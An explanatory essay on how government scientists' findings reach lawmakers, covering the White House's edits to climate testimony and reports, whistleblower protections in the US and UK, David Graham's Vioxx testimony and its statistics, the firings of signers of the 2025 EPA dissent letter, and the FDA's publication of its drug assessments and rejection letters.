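On 23 October 2007 Julie Gerberding, the director of the CDC, testified to the Senate environment committee about climate change and health. *Controversy Surrounding Climate Change Testimony* (2007), a chronology from the American Institute of Physics, records that OMB had cut her draft from twelve pages to six. She still told senators to expect "a broad range of impacts on the health of Americans", but the cleared text no longer described most of them. DeSmog, a climate news site that published the draft with the deletions marked, listed the missing subjects, which included extreme weather, air pollution, allergies, infections spread by food and water, and shortages of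 both.

The edits to Gerberding's testimony came out through the press, not through a question she had arranged. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Hushing Up the Health Hazards of Climate Change* (2008) says that after the hearing an unnamed CDC official told the Associated Press the testimony had been "eviscerated". The news agency also obtained the draft. Within two days Barbara Boxer, who chaired the committee, had published a copy showing the edits and written to President Bush asking who was involved. Two House Democrats asked the White House science office for its records.

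The White House said parts of the draft did not match the latest report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. California Healthline's *U.S. Senate Democrats Fault White House for Edited CDC Testimony* reports that Boxer released both documents side by side, so readers could check this explanation. John Marburger, the president's science adviser, said his staff had suggested corrections and asked for clarification but had not sought to remove sections. If he was right, OMB responded to doubts about particular statements by deleting the pages that contained them.

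Gerberding said that the edits had not changed her message, that she was "perfectly happy" with her testimony, and that she had been able to discuss the health risks frankly with the senators. Her account deserves some weight because she knew the subject and had answered questions without a script, but she worked for the administration whose edits she was defending. In July 2008 Jason Burnett, a former EPA official, wrote to Boxer that the environmental council and the vice president's office had both sought deletions, which Boxer could not have learned from the marked-up draft.

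### Cooney's edits

Reports go through review, just as testimony does. Philip Cooney, a lawyer, worked for more than 15 years at the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade association, where his last role was leading the climate team. In 2001 he became chief of staff at the White House environmental council and began editing federal climate reports.

The House Oversight Committee counted at least 181 edits that Cooney and a colleague made to the government's plan for climate research to stress uncertainty, and at least 113 more that played down the human role in warming. Cooney changed "will" to "may" in a statement that warming would affect Arctic land. The council changed "potentially severe" effects to "potentially significant (positive or negative)" ones. Dozens of the edits remained in the final 2003 plan.

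Cooney also edited *Our Changing Planet*, an annual report to Congress. The scientists in charge accepted about 80 per cent of the council's roughly 110 changes and disputed some of the rest. One disputed edit implied that climate models would give useful information about ecosystems only "in the long run". The scientists answered that research was already providing such information, but the phrase stayed in.

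In an EPA report on the environment, Cooney deleted a finding by the National Research Council, part of the national science academy, that greenhouse gases from human activity were raising temperatures. He replaced it with a statement that some activities emitted gases that "may affect" the balance of radiation. He also added a reference to a paper that the American Petroleum Institute had helped fund, and wrote on the cover sheet, "These changes must be made." EPA staff warned that the edited text would misrepresent the science. The agency's head, Christine Todd Whitman, removed the climate section.

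These edits became public because Rick Piltz, who had worked in the climate programme's office, resigned in 2005 and gave marked-up drafts to the *New York Times*. Cooney left the White House within days and joined ExxonMobil. The House committee began its investigation in July 2006 under a Republican chairman, with Democratic support. It obtained about 27,000 pages of documents, questioned Cooney under oath and held two hearings. Democrats controlled the House by the time it finished. AIP reported that the committee approved its findings on a party-line vote.

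In the House Oversight Committee's *Preliminary Minority Views on Draft Committee Report* (2007), the dissenting Republicans argued that James Mahoney, the scientist who directed the climate programme, had the final say over its reports and rejected some edits. They also argued that Whitman herself had decided to drop the EPA section, and that the majority had not asked independent scientists to assess each edit. The last point has merit because the majority's totals do not show how many edits were scientifically reasonable, or how many went in the opposite direction.

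Cooney testified that he had relied on the National Research Council's 2001 report. This is a good defence of some of his edits. The council had described the understanding of links between climate and health as "in its infancy", so he had grounds to question confident claims about health. But the finding he deleted from the EPA report came from the same council report.

### What a comparison of drafts can prove

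Comparing two drafts shows exactly which words changed. To judge whether a change improved the text, a lawmaker also needs a standard that both sides accept. Boxer used the IPCC report because the White House had cited it, and the National Research Council's report served the same purpose in Cooney's case. Reviewers' comments can also help. Those on Karl's draft show that OMB doubted one sentence because it had not seen the figure before, not because it knew the figure was false.

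The first draft is hard to get. The environmental council and the Commerce Department resisted many of the House committee's requests, and the committee's leaders were still negotiating with the council in August 2007, a year after hearing Karl's testimony. A leak is quicker but usually puts an employee at risk. A prearranged question is quicker still and needs no documents, but the witness has to know about the change and be willing to disown it.

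A committee that has seen no drafts can ask every government scientist a more general question: "Did anyone outside your research team change a factual statement in this testimony, and do you agree with the change?" A witness who is content with the edits, as Gerberding was, can say so.

### Which edits clearance can justify

The main argument for clearance, which also underlies the Osmotherly Rules, is that a legislature should hear a single government position. If NASA favoured a carbon tax and the Treasury opposed it, Congress would not know whether the president would sign the tax into law or defend it at the next election. Vought says the aim is that the administration "speaks with one voice" on legislation. Circulating a draft also gives other agencies a chance to correct it. A health official may make a mistake about the atmosphere that a NOAA scientist would spot immediately.

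This argument applies to changes to a recommendation made in the administration's name. OMB was entitled to tell Hansen that the president did not support acting on the greenhouse effect alone, though it should not have presented that as Hansen's opinion. The argument also applies to requests for a source. Karl gave a figure of more than 95 per cent, and seven months later the IPCC adopted a lower one, more than 90 per cent, so OMB was right to ask for his source. If Karl had no good answer, the remedy was to lower the number or label it as his own judgement, not to delete the sentence and leave Congress without any estimate.

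The need for a single policy does not justify changing a scientist's reported findings. A president can accept that a risk is serious and still oppose a law against it, for instance because of its cost. Where the line between fact and policy is unclear, OMB can add its objection under its own name. Similarly, OMB's budget rules already let it attach material supporting the president's figure when an agency has the legal right to send Congress its own budget request, and the agency's witnesses must be ready to explain both. Section 8 of Circular A-19 would produce the same result for a disputed finding, if agencies felt able to use it.

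## Testifying without the agency's agreement

An official whose superiors will not clear a finding can still give it to lawmakers. US federal employees have had a legal right to do so since 1912. British civil servants have no such right, though the law protects what they tell a committee when they testify. In both countries, the law mostly offers redress after a superior has punished the official, which may be long after the legislature has voted.

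### American law

Presidents Theodore Roosevelt and William Howard Taft forbade federal employees to approach Congress except through the heads of their departments. Congress overrode them with the Lloyd-La Follette Act of 1912. Part of the act survives as section 7211 of title 5 of the US Code. It bars anyone from interfering with employees' right to petition Congress, "individually or collectively", or to give information to any member or committee. But the section contains no penalty for superiors who interfere and no procedure for employees to enforce it.

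The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 provides a complaint procedure, but for a narrower range of disclosures. It forbids an agency to punish an employee for revealing what the employee reasonably believes is a breach of the law, gross mismanagement, a gross waste of money, an abuse of authority or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Amendments in 2012 also protected employees who reveal the censorship of research, if the censorship would lead to one of those things. The employee complains first to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation, and can then appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, a panel of three presidential appointees. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the agency must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure.

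The Act can protect employees who turn out to be wrong, as long as their belief was reasonable. But it does not protect a reviewer who merely thinks that a drug works less well than its maker claims, because that opinion reveals no danger or wrongdoing. Nor does it cover an objection to a lawful policy decision on its own. Telling the public is riskier than telling Congress. An engineer at CAISI who gave a newspaper a developer's trade secrets would probably lose the Act's protection, because another law forbids that disclosure. The same engineer could more safely take evidence of a danger to a Senate committee.

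Congress's yearly spending laws also bar agencies from paying the salary of any official who prevents, or threatens to prevent, an employee from communicating directly with Congress. In 2003 Thomas Scully, who ran the Medicare health programme, told its chief actuary, Richard Foster, that he would be fired if he gave Congress his cost estimates for a bill on prescription drugs. Foster expected the bill to cost more than $500 billion over ten years, while Congress's budget office had put it at $395 billion. The Government Accountability Office concluded in September 2004 that Scully's pay had been unlawful and that the health department should recover it. The department disagreed. By then Scully had left, and the bill had been law for nine months. Presidents have also resisted the ban. When Barack Obama signed the 2009 version, he said that it did not limit his authority over employees' communications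 with Congress that would reveal confidential information.

### British law

Parliamentary privilege protects a British official who gives evidence to a select committee, as paragraph 19 of the Osmotherly Rules recognises. The Bill of Rights of 1689 bars courts from questioning what people say in parliamentary proceedings, so if the AISI tester told the business committee about the failed safeguard, the company could not sue them over that evidence. A department that punished the tester for giving it could be in contempt of Parliament, and an Act of 1892 makes it a crime to punish a witness for evidence given to a committee in good faith.

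Parliamentary privilege does not help an official get to testify, because the minister still chooses whom to send. It also may not cover private dealings with a member of Parliament. In 2008 police arrested Christopher Galley, a junior Home Office official, for passing documents to Damian Green, an opposition MP, and then arrested Green. Prosecutors charged neither of them, but the Home Office dismissed Galley.

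The Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998 covers some of these private disclosures. It protects workers who reveal crimes, breaches of legal duty, dangers to health or safety, or attempts to conceal any of these. MPs have been on the official list of people who can receive such disclosures since 2014, but only for subjects that the list assigns to a regulator or similar body. The UK has no general AI regulator, so a finding about a model's ability to hack computers might not match any entry, and the tester would then have to meet stricter conditions for protection. The Act does not protect disclosures that are themselves crimes, for example under the Official Secrets Act, which could apply to some of AISI's work on national security.

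An employment tribunal that finds for a whistleblower usually awards money. In February 2025 a tribunal ruled that the Foreign Office had unfairly dismissed Josie Stewart, an official who had told the BBC three years earlier about the government's handling of the evacuation of Kabul.

### Graham's study of Vioxx

On 18 November 2004, David Graham, associate director for science in the FDA's Office of Drug Safety, told the Senate Finance Committee that his agency had failed to protect Americans from the painkiller Vioxx. Merck had sold the drug since 1999, mainly for arthritis, and sales had reached $2.5 billion a year. The company had withdrawn it on 30 September, after the APPROVe trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

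An earlier Merck trial, VIGOR, had found about five times as many heart attacks among patients on high-dose Vioxx as among those on an older drug, naproxen. Merck said the difference arose because naproxen protected the heart. Charles Grassley, the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, said in the committee's *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (2005) that the FDA received the VIGOR results in June 2000 but the drug's label did not change until April 2002. Graham thought the agency should have banned the high dose.

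To measure the risk in ordinary use, Graham worked for nearly three years with Kaiser Permanente, a health insurer and hospital group in California. The researchers started with the records of about 1.4 million members who had taken Vioxx or a related painkiller between 1999 and 2001. They found 8,143 who had suffered a heart attack or sudden cardiac death, and matched each with up to four members of the same age and sex who had not. Then they compared which painkillers the two groups had taken.

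In *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH* (2004), Graham reported that high-dose Vioxx multiplied the risk by 3.7 and low-dose Vioxx by 1.5, compared with the rival drug Celebrex. When *The Lancet* published the study in January 2005, the high-dose ratio was 3.6. Few members had taken that dose, so the 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) was wide, from 1.3 to 10.1. The low-dose interval ran from just under 1 to 2.2, so it included the possibility of no extra risk. Insurance records also contain little about smoking or aspirin use, both of which affect the heart. The study was strong evidence against the high dose but weaker evidence against the low dose.

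### From risk ratios to 88,000 cases

A risk ratio cannot tell a senator how many people a drug has harmed. That takes two more numbers, how much of the drug people took and how often they would have had heart attacks without it:

excess cases = patient-years of use × normal yearly rate × (risk ratio − 1)

Suppose a million people take a drug for a year, and 1 per cent of them would have a heart attack that year without it. If the drug doubles the risk, it causes 10,000 extra heart attacks, and if it multiplies the risk by five, it causes 40,000.

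Graham's report on the Kaiser study estimated that Vioxx had caused nearly 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the US. He called this "extremely conservative" and gave the senators a second estimate of 88,000 to 139,000 people, 30 to 40 per cent of whom he thought had probably died. The second estimate used risk ratios from Merck's own trials instead of the Kaiser study, about five for the high dose from VIGOR and about two for the low dose from APPROVe. The version in *The Lancet* applied these risk ratios to about 107 million US prescriptions, about 18 per cent of them for the high dose.

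Graham was shrewd to use Merck's trials because, as he pointed out, the larger estimate then did not depend on the Kaiser data, and anyone who rejected his study would still have to explain Merck's results. The FDA also regarded randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets which drug, as the best evidence. But VIGOR compared Vioxx with naproxen, and if naproxen protected the heart, the fivefold ratio exaggerated the harm from Vioxx. In APPROVe, the extra risk became clear only after about 18 months, and many patients had taken Vioxx for much less time. The estimates of 28,000 and 139,000 differ by a factor of five because of choices like these, and a committee could usefully have asked Graham to go through them one at a time.

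### The pressure Graham described

Graham had planned to present the Kaiser results at a conference in Bordeaux in August 2004 and conclude that doctors should not prescribe high-dose Vioxx. He told the committee that managers pressed him to change this conclusion and warned him that he could not present the work otherwise. The director of the Office of New Drugs, which had approved Vioxx, wrote in an email that the FDA was "not contemplating" a warning against the high dose, and suggested that Graham change his conclusions. The agency's plans were a poor scientific reason to change them, since those plans do not affect a study's result.

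At a meeting on 22 September, a senior manager in Graham's own office called the study "a scientific rumor". Merck withdrew the drug eight days later. By the time of the hearing, a leading medical journal had accepted Graham's paper, but his managers still had not cleared it for publication.

On the eve of the hearing, the FDA's acting head, Lester Crawford, publicly criticised Graham, and news reports quoted the agency as calling him "a maverick who did not follow Agency protocols". Grassley told the Senate Finance Committee that this looked like an attempt to intimidate a witness. He added that Graham's immediate supervisor had called the paper "an excellent study". He also said that Crawford had met Graham earlier that month and asked him to consider helping improve the agency's drug safety programme.

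### States, cities and aircraft

To help each senator picture his estimate, Graham included two tables at the end of his written testimony. They showed what share of adults in the committee members' states and cities would have been affected if 100,000 cases had all occurred there. The share was 1 per cent in Florida, 5 per cent in Iowa and 27 per cent in Wyoming. Graham told Grassley, who represented Iowa, that the figure for Des Moines was 67 per cent.

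These figures show that 100,000 is a large number, but they don't show what happened in any state. They also rank the states backwards. Wyoming comes top because it has the fewest people, but for the same reason it would have had the fewest cases. If the 100,000 had been spread evenly across the population, there would have been about 5,800 in Florida, 1,000 in Iowa and 170 in Wyoming. Those numbers would have been estimates of actual harm, and they would have interested the same senators for the same reason. Graham also described the percentages as shares of a state's "entire" population, although the tables counted only adults. In Wyoming, 100,000 is about 20 per cent of the whole population.

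For his other comparison, Graham asked the senators to imagine airliners carrying 150 to 200 people each. He equated his range of cases with 500 to 900 of them "dropping from the sky", or two to four a week for five years. He asked the committee to ignore "the obvious difference in fatality rates", which is large because most people survive a heart attack and hardly anyone survives such a crash. If the comparison counted only the deaths Graham estimated, it would come to between one and three aircraft a fortnight. Later in the written testimony he dropped the qualification and wrote that "jumbo jetliners" had been falling every week while no one else at the FDA was concerned.

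The aircraft comparison made clear, as percentages often do not, that a small risk to each person can add up to a national disaster when millions are exposed. The risk to one patient has to be worked out separately. Grassley said that about 20 million people had reportedly taken Vioxx, so Graham's range implies that the drug harmed between about one user in 230 and one in 140. A lawmaker deciding whether patients should be free to accept that risk would also need to know the drug's benefit. Senator Don Nickles brought this up, saying that Vioxx had probably saved some lives by reducing stomach bleeding.

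### What the FDA and Merck replied

Sandra Kweder, acting director of the Office of New Drugs, testified for the FDA. She argued that the agency had worked with Merck to tell doctors about the risk and had pressed for long-term trials, one of which had produced the evidence that led to the withdrawal. Her testimony is a fair answer to the charge that the FDA did nothing, but it does not explain why managers wanted Graham to alter a conclusion in August.

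Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, said that the company had believed in the drug, had disclosed its trial results, and had withdrawn Vioxx within days of learning about APPROVe. He told the senators that his own wife had taken it until the day of the withdrawal. That was evidence that he sincerely believed in the drug, but he could still have been wrong about it. He also repeated the company's explanation of VIGOR, that naproxen had lowered the number of heart attacks in the comparison group.

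Senator Orrin Hatch objected to how Grassley had organised the hearing. Members had eight days' notice, and three of Hatch's staff, including a physician, could not read even a third of the documents in the committee's office. A court order prevented them from making copies. Kweder and Gilmartin would also speak last, when some senators might have left. Nickles did leave before Graham spoke, though he said he would try to return. Grassley answered that few members had used the time they had. Hatch was defending Merck, but he was right that a committee that has read few of the documents depends heavily on the witness it hears first.

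### Which of Graham's claims held up

Graham's central claim held up well. Earlier that month, *The Lancet* had published an analysis that pooled 18 randomised trials and found patients on Vioxx had about 2.2 times as many heart attacks as patients in the comparison groups. It also found that any protective effect of naproxen was too small to explain the VIGOR results. In February 2005 a panel of outside advisers to the FDA agreed unanimously that Vioxx raised the risk of heart disease. The panel still voted 17 to 15 that the drug could return to the market, because some members thought the benefit to certain patients was worth the risk, but Merck did not bring it back.

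Nobody has confirmed the range of 88,000 to 139,000, and probably nobody can. A heart attack that Vioxx caused looks like any other, so researchers can only estimate the total from risk ratios and prescription numbers, as Graham did.

When a senator asked which other drugs worried him, Graham named five. Pfizer withdrew the painkiller Bextra in 2005, and Abbott withdrew the weight-loss drug Meridia in 2010 after a trial found that it increased heart attacks and strokes. The active ingredients of the other three are still in use: Accutane for acne, Serevent for asthma, and Crestor, which became one of the world's most widely prescribed cholesterol drugs. A senator who trusted Graham on all five because he had been right about Vioxx would have judged Crestor too harshly.

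The Government Accountability Office reported in 2006 that the FDA had no clear process for deciding what to do about the safety of drugs already on sale. The Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, reached similar conclusions the same year. Graham had told the senators not to expect "anything meaningful or effective" from the institute's review, but its report helped shape the law that followed.

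### The 2007 law

In September 2007 Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act. Vioxx was one of several reasons, along with antidepressants that increased suicidal thoughts in some children and a diabetes drug suspected of causing heart attacks.

Before the Act, the FDA had to negotiate a new warning with the company, and its main threat was to take the drug off the market. Now, when the FDA learns of a serious new risk, the company has 30 days to propose a label change or explain why none is needed. Discussions are normally limited to another 30 days, after which the agency can order the change. The Act also lets the FDA require safety studies of drugs already on sale, limit how doctors use them, and fine companies that do not comply. It also required the agency to build a system by 2012 that would apply the Kaiser method on a much larger scale, looking for side effects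 in the health records of 100 million people.

Another provision deals with the difficulty Graham had publishing his paper. If an FDA employee submits a scientific article for clearance and gets no answer within 30 days, the employee may treat it as cleared, as long as it carries a statement that it does not represent the agency's views. A manager can still ask for changes, but can no longer block a paper by not responding.

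Congress did not create the independent drug safety office that Grassley wanted, so the officials who approve a drug still help decide whether to act against it later. Graham remained at the FDA. He was well known by then, and the committee chairman who defended him belonged to the president's party.

### The EPA declaration of dissent

On 30 June 2025 EPA staff published a "declaration of dissent" addressed to the agency's head, Lee Zeldin, and to members of Congress. The declaration accused the agency of contradicting its own scientific assessments, misleading the public about climate change and dismantling its research office, according to the Climate Science Legal Defense Fund's *Betanzo v. EPA Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit by one of the signers. The signers said they were writing in a personal capacity, on their own time and without agency resources. Hundreds of employees signed anonymously.

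The agency began identifying those who had given their names, and on 3 July it started putting them on leave. Bloomberg Government's *EPA Suspensions Raise Concern About Workers' Free Speech Rights* (2025) reported that 139 employees were put on leave. Government Executive's *EPA workers fired over dissent letter appeal to MSPB* (2025) counted around 15 dismissals, including seven of employees in their first, probationary year. By the following summer the count was 20, according to a letter from 22 senators published by Senator Van Hollen's office (2026). The letter also said that the EPA had suspended the rest of the roughly 140 people it had placed on leave.

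The EPA's lawyers had advised against this. On 2 July Nate Nichols, an agency employment lawyer, wrote that the declaration was probably protected speech and that punishing its signers would carry "significant legal risk". E&E News' *Trump EPA punished dissenters despite 'legal risk' warning* reports that he relied on *Pickering v. Board of Education*, a 1968 Supreme Court case. Under that ruling, the constitutional right to free speech protects public employees who speak as private citizens about matters of public concern, if their speech does not interfere with their jobs. The agency's ethics lawyers had also found nothing wrong.

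The EPA argued that the declaration did interfere. In a dismissal notice, the EPA (2025) told one signer that the agency need not tolerate conduct that undermines its decisions, and that employees must avoid damaging morale and causing "disharmony". An employer can have a legitimate interest in both. But the agency announced a "zero-tolerance policy" on the day it suspended the signers, before investigating whether the declaration had disrupted anyone's work.

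*Pickering* is less useful to a scientist with a specific finding. The Supreme Court held in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) that the constitution does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. A toxicologist who signs a general protest at home may therefore have a stronger free-speech claim than one who reports a dangerous residue in an official memo, though a lawmaker would learn more from the memo. The second toxicologist would have to rely on the Whistleblower Protection Act. That Act is a less certain defence for the signers, because parts of the declaration objected to policies that may have been lawful.

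The case of Elin Warn Betanzo, who brought the lawsuit, is unusual because her job was to give independent advice. She is a drinking water engineer who helped expose the lead poisoning in Flint, Michigan, and she sat part-time on a council that advises the EPA. According to the Climate Science Legal Defense Fund, which represents her, the agency suspended her for six months without interviewing her and dismissed her in January 2026.

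Six other signers took a different legal route, appealing to the Merit Systems Protection Board in December 2025 with help from Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), which supports environmental officials. The appeal was still pending in April 2026, according to PEER's *Trump EPA punished dissenters despite legal risk warning*. An employment lawyer quoted in E&E News' *Zeldin disciplined EPA dissenters after ethics office found no 'concern'* cautioned that the agency lawyers' emails would support the employees' case but would not be enough on their own to win it.

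Employees on probation have fewer rights of appeal. Seven of them argue that the EPA chose to fire them for that reason, according to Wagner's *Fired EPA dissenters sue for reinstatement, alleging First Amendment violations* (2026). They sued in federal courts in Washington and Illinois (SEJ, *Seven Former EPA Workers File Lawsuits Alleging Unjust Firings*). One of them, Alexander Cole, who was a biologist at an EPA toxicology laboratory in Minnesota, told Great Lakes Now that firing the signers "sets a very dangerous precedent". In September the employees' union also sued, alleging that Zeldin had ended its contract partly to make disciplining signers easier (Wagner, *EPA union sues management over contract termination*, 2026).

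Neither the board nor a court appears to have ruled on the signers' dismissals by the end of November 2026, 17 months after the declaration. The closest ruling concerned a prosecutor, Maurene Comey. In October a federal judge in New York rejected the government's argument that Article II of the constitution, which sets out the president's powers, allowed it to dismiss her despite the civil service laws (Wagner, *Judge*, 2026). The judge ordered the Justice Department to reinstate Comey with back pay, and the department appealed (Lorrain, *Judge Rules Against Politicalization of DOJ's Workforce*, 2026). If the ruling is upheld, it will prevent the EPA from using the same argument, but the signers will still have to win their own cases.

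The bodies meant to enforce the protections also answer increasingly to the president. The Merit Systems Protection Board backed the president's power to fire administrative judges without cause in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Agency Judges' Job Protections Take Hit in Boost for Trump Power* (2026). The senators sent a copy of their letter to the Office of Special Counsel, whose acting head, Jamieson Greer, was also the president's trade representative. Because the senators were in the minority, they could ask Zeldin to reinstate the signers but could not subpoena him. The EPA's press office gave no substantive reply when Bogardus asked about the letter for *Senate Democrats demand EPA rehire dissent letter signers* (2026).

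Staff at other agencies published similar letters under the same laws, with very different results. PEER reports that NASA and the National Science Foundation disciplined no signers, and that most signers at the National Institutes of Health faced no action. The Federal Emergency Management Agency put more than a dozen signers on paid leave for eight months and then reinstated them. If PEER's comparison is right, signers' treatment depended less on the law than on who ran the agency, though PEER has a side in the dispute.

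## Publishing the agency's assessment beside the company's

FDA reviewers regularly contradict drug companies in public as part of their ordinary work, because the agency publishes its own written assessment of the evidence before public meetings of outside experts. They do not have to volunteer, as the EPA staff who signed the declaration of dissent did. Some of those EPA staff lost their jobs for signing. Since 2025 the FDA has also published many of its letters explaining to companies why it will not approve their drugs. These documents are about products, not bills, so they do not need the White House clearance that testimony needs, and a senator's staff can download them.

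### Two documents about one drug

When the FDA faces a difficult decision about a drug, it can convene an advisory committee of outside doctors, statisticians and other experts, usually including a patient or consumer representative. For a drug with a new active ingredient, it must either consult a committee before approval or explain why it did not.

The company writes a briefing document that summarises its trials and argues for approval. The FDA's reviewers write their own document about the same trials. They have the records of individual patients, so they can rerun the company's analyses. The agency posts both documents and its questions for the advisory panel at least two working days before the panel meets. At the meeting, the company and the reviewers each present their case, and members of the public may speak. The panel then discusses the questions and votes. According to the House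 Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees' *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), the FDA generally follows the panel's recommendation but does not have to.

In June 2024, for example, a panel considered MDMA, also known as ecstasy, as a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. In two trials run by the manufacturer, Lykos Therapeutics, patients who took MDMA during therapy improved more than patients who took a placebo. The FDA's reviewers accepted those results in their document, but they pointed out that most patients could tell which treatment they had received, so hope or disappointment might explain part of the difference. They added that Lykos had not properly recorded effects such as euphoria, information they needed to judge the risk of abuse. Because the reviewers could raise these concerns in the document, they did not have to leak a memo or arrange a question with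 a senator. The panel voted 9 to 2 that the data did not show the treatment to be effective, and the FDA declined to approve it that August.

Anyone who reads both documents can see which facts the two sides agree on and where their interpretations differ. With MDMA, both sides agreed on how much the patients had improved but disagreed about the cause. Separate documents don't necessarily mean that the two sides disagree. The FDA's neurology panel received both documents in April 2018 for an epilepsy drug derived from cannabis, and then backed the drug unanimously.

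But the agency controls much of this process. It decides whether to hold a meeting, and in September 2025 its chief drug regulator, George Tidmarsh, said he wanted to move away from panels on individual drugs. One still met in July 2026 to vote on treatments for muscular dystrophy and melanoma, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*, a bulletin from a society of regulatory specialists. The FDA also chooses the panel members. Another July issue of the bulletin reported that FDA staff had raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest before a panel on peptides. A lawmaker would learn less from a vote by people with a stake in the product than from the reviewers' document.

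### What companies left out of their announcements

When the FDA decides not to approve a drug as submitted, it sends the company a complete response letter explaining why. The reasons can include weak evidence that the drug works, dangerous side effects or problems at a factory, and the letter often explains how the company could fix them. Until 2025 the FDA normally kept these letters confidential unless it later approved the drug, so investors, patients and lawmakers had to rely on what the company chose to announce.

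Peter Lurie, then an associate commissioner at the FDA, and his colleagues measured how much the companies left out. Their paper, *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs*, appeared in the medical journal *The BMJ* in 2015. They split 61 letters that the agency had sent between August 2008 and June 2013 into 687 statements, each giving a reason for refusal. RAPS explains that a letter calling a drug unsafe, ineffective and badly manufactured would yield three statements. The researchers then searched for the company's press release about each letter and counted a statement as matched if the release covered the same issue, which is a fairly generous test.

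Researchers found no press release for 11 of the 61 letters. In another 13 cases, the release matched none of the FDA's statements, as Peter Doshi, an editor at The BMJ, noted in the journal's *The many problems of the research enterprise*. So for about two letters in five, the public got none of the FDA's reasons from a company press release.

| What the FDA wrote | Number | Matched in a press release |
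|---|---|---|
| All reasons for refusal | 687 statements | 93 (14%) |
| Reasons about whether the drug worked | 191 statements | 30 (16%) |
| Reasons about safety | 150 statements | 22 (15%) |
| A call for a new trial of safety or effectiveness | 32 letters | 19 (59%) |
| A higher death rate among treated patients | 7 letters | 1 |

Lurie and colleagues acknowledged that press releases are short. Nobody would expect a company to list every fault that the FDA found in its packaging, so the 14 per cent figure is less damning than it looks. Managed Healthcare Executive (2015) quotes Lurie as saying that the statements companies did make were typically accurate. Some companies also told investors more in filings to the US financial regulator. Of the 33 letters that companies mentioned in both a press release and a filing, seven had a filing with more information than the release.

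Karst and Torrente (2015), lawyers who specialise in FDA matters, made a related objection in *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions*: the researchers had not shown how many of the 687 reasons were "material", meaning important enough to affect an investor's decision. This is a good objection to the overall percentage but a weak one to the last two rows of the table. Even a company short of space could have mentioned the deaths. A new trial can delay a drug by years, but in 13 of the 32 cases where the FDA asked for one, no press release mentioned the request.

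The lawyers also suspected that the paper was advocacy by an agency tired of staying silent while companies criticised it. The researchers did work for the FDA and did discuss the case for publishing the letters. So did Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), whose *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* covers letters in which the FDA declines to begin a review. Companies had disclosed only 16 of 103 such letters, and 35 of the 644 reasons in them. Outsiders could not check either result against the original letters while those stayed confidential, which is an argument for publishing them.

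### The FDA opens its files

On 10 July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 complete response letters. In its announcement, the agency cited the 2015 study and said that companies "often misrepresent" its reasons for refusing a drug. But Lurie and his colleagues had mainly found omissions. Although omissions can mislead people, a lawmaker who cited the study to accuse a company of lying would be claiming more than it showed.

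The first batch made little new information public because most of the letters, which covered drugs that the FDA had since approved, were already in the agency's public files (Wicks and Butler, 2025, *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy*). The important change came on 4 September, when the FDA released 89 letters about applications that were still pending or that companies had withdrawn. It also promised to publish new letters promptly after sending them, naming the companies but removing trade secrets, confidential commercial information and personal details.

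The case of relacorilant tested the new policy. Corcept Therapeutics had applied to sell the drug for the effects of Cushing's syndrome, a disorder caused by too much of the hormone cortisol. On 31 December 2025 Corcept announced that the FDA had declined to approve the drug without more evidence of effectiveness. The company said that its main trial had met its goal and that it was "surprised and disappointed". Its shares lost half their value that day.

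At the end of January the FDA published a corrected version of its letter. According to Fierce Biotech's *Corcept submitted lead asset for approval despite FDA flagging risk*, the agency wrote that it had told Corcept "on several occasions" before the application that it was concerned that the company's trials might not be adequate. It had also told Corcept to "expect significant review issues" if it applied anyway. Choudhury (2026) reported that the shares fell another 16 per cent, and that an analyst at the bank UBS thought the FDA rarely used such language in a rejection letter. Bloomberg Government's *Corcept Investor Sues Over High Cortisol Drug's FDA Rejection* (2026) reported that a pension fund sued in February, alleging that Corcept had misled investors by describing its evidence as powerful.

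Corcept had reported the FDA's main reason for the refusal correctly, and a company can receive a warning and still honestly expect to succeed. But Corcept's announcement left out the FDA's warnings, which only the company and the agency had known about. Before 2025, an FDA official could not have corrected the impression that the refusal came without warning unless they disclosed confidential information.

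Publishing an agency's assessment can also prompt the company to explain its side. When Ascelia Pharma announced in July 2026 that the FDA had turned down Orviglance, a drug that makes liver tumours easier to see on scans, it gave few details. The FDA's published letter was much more specific. One group of radiologists had found no advantage for Orviglance, so Ascelia had three new radiologists read the same images. The FDA suspected that knowledge of the first results had influenced how the company trained the second group. Within days, according to PharmaVoice, Ascelia published a longer statement saying that the new readers knew nothing of the earlier results and that it had discussed the second reading with the FDA beforehand. A lawmaker still could not tell who was right, but could now ask for the training materials and the minutes of those discussions.

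In the same month, Galderma told the public more than the FDA did. The agency had refused to approve the company's rival to Botox because of problems at a factory, and had blacked out most of the details in the published letter. Galderma disclosed a concern about its laboratory methods and said the FDA had raised none about safety or effectiveness. The agency had also redacted whole sections of a letter to another company, Grace Therapeutics. Heavy redaction may be justified for manufacturing problems, which often involve trade secrets, but it leaves readers as dependent on the company as before.

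### The fight over publication

In April 2026 an unnamed drug company petitioned the FDA to stop publishing rejection letters. Dickos and Butler (2026) describe its case in *CRL Release Update*. The company's lawyers examined 127 published letters about unapproved drugs and found at least 36 that revealed an application nobody had publicly acknowledged before. They said four contained detailed clinical information that competitors could use. They also argued that a rejection letter gives only the FDA's side, and that the bad publicity might lead a company to abandon a drug it could have fixed. At a minimum, they wanted the FDA to warn a company before publishing its letter. BioSpace reported that the company would then have 10 days to object.

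Part of this complaint is legal. The FDA's regulations restrict what it may reveal about an unapproved drug, including, in many cases, that an application exists. In 2015, Lurie and his colleagues noted that the agency would probably have to change its regulations before it could release the letters, but it began releasing them a decade later without doing so. RAPS's *Expert* reports that Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, told an industry conference in June 2026 that the practice broke those regulations and the law on how agencies make decisions.

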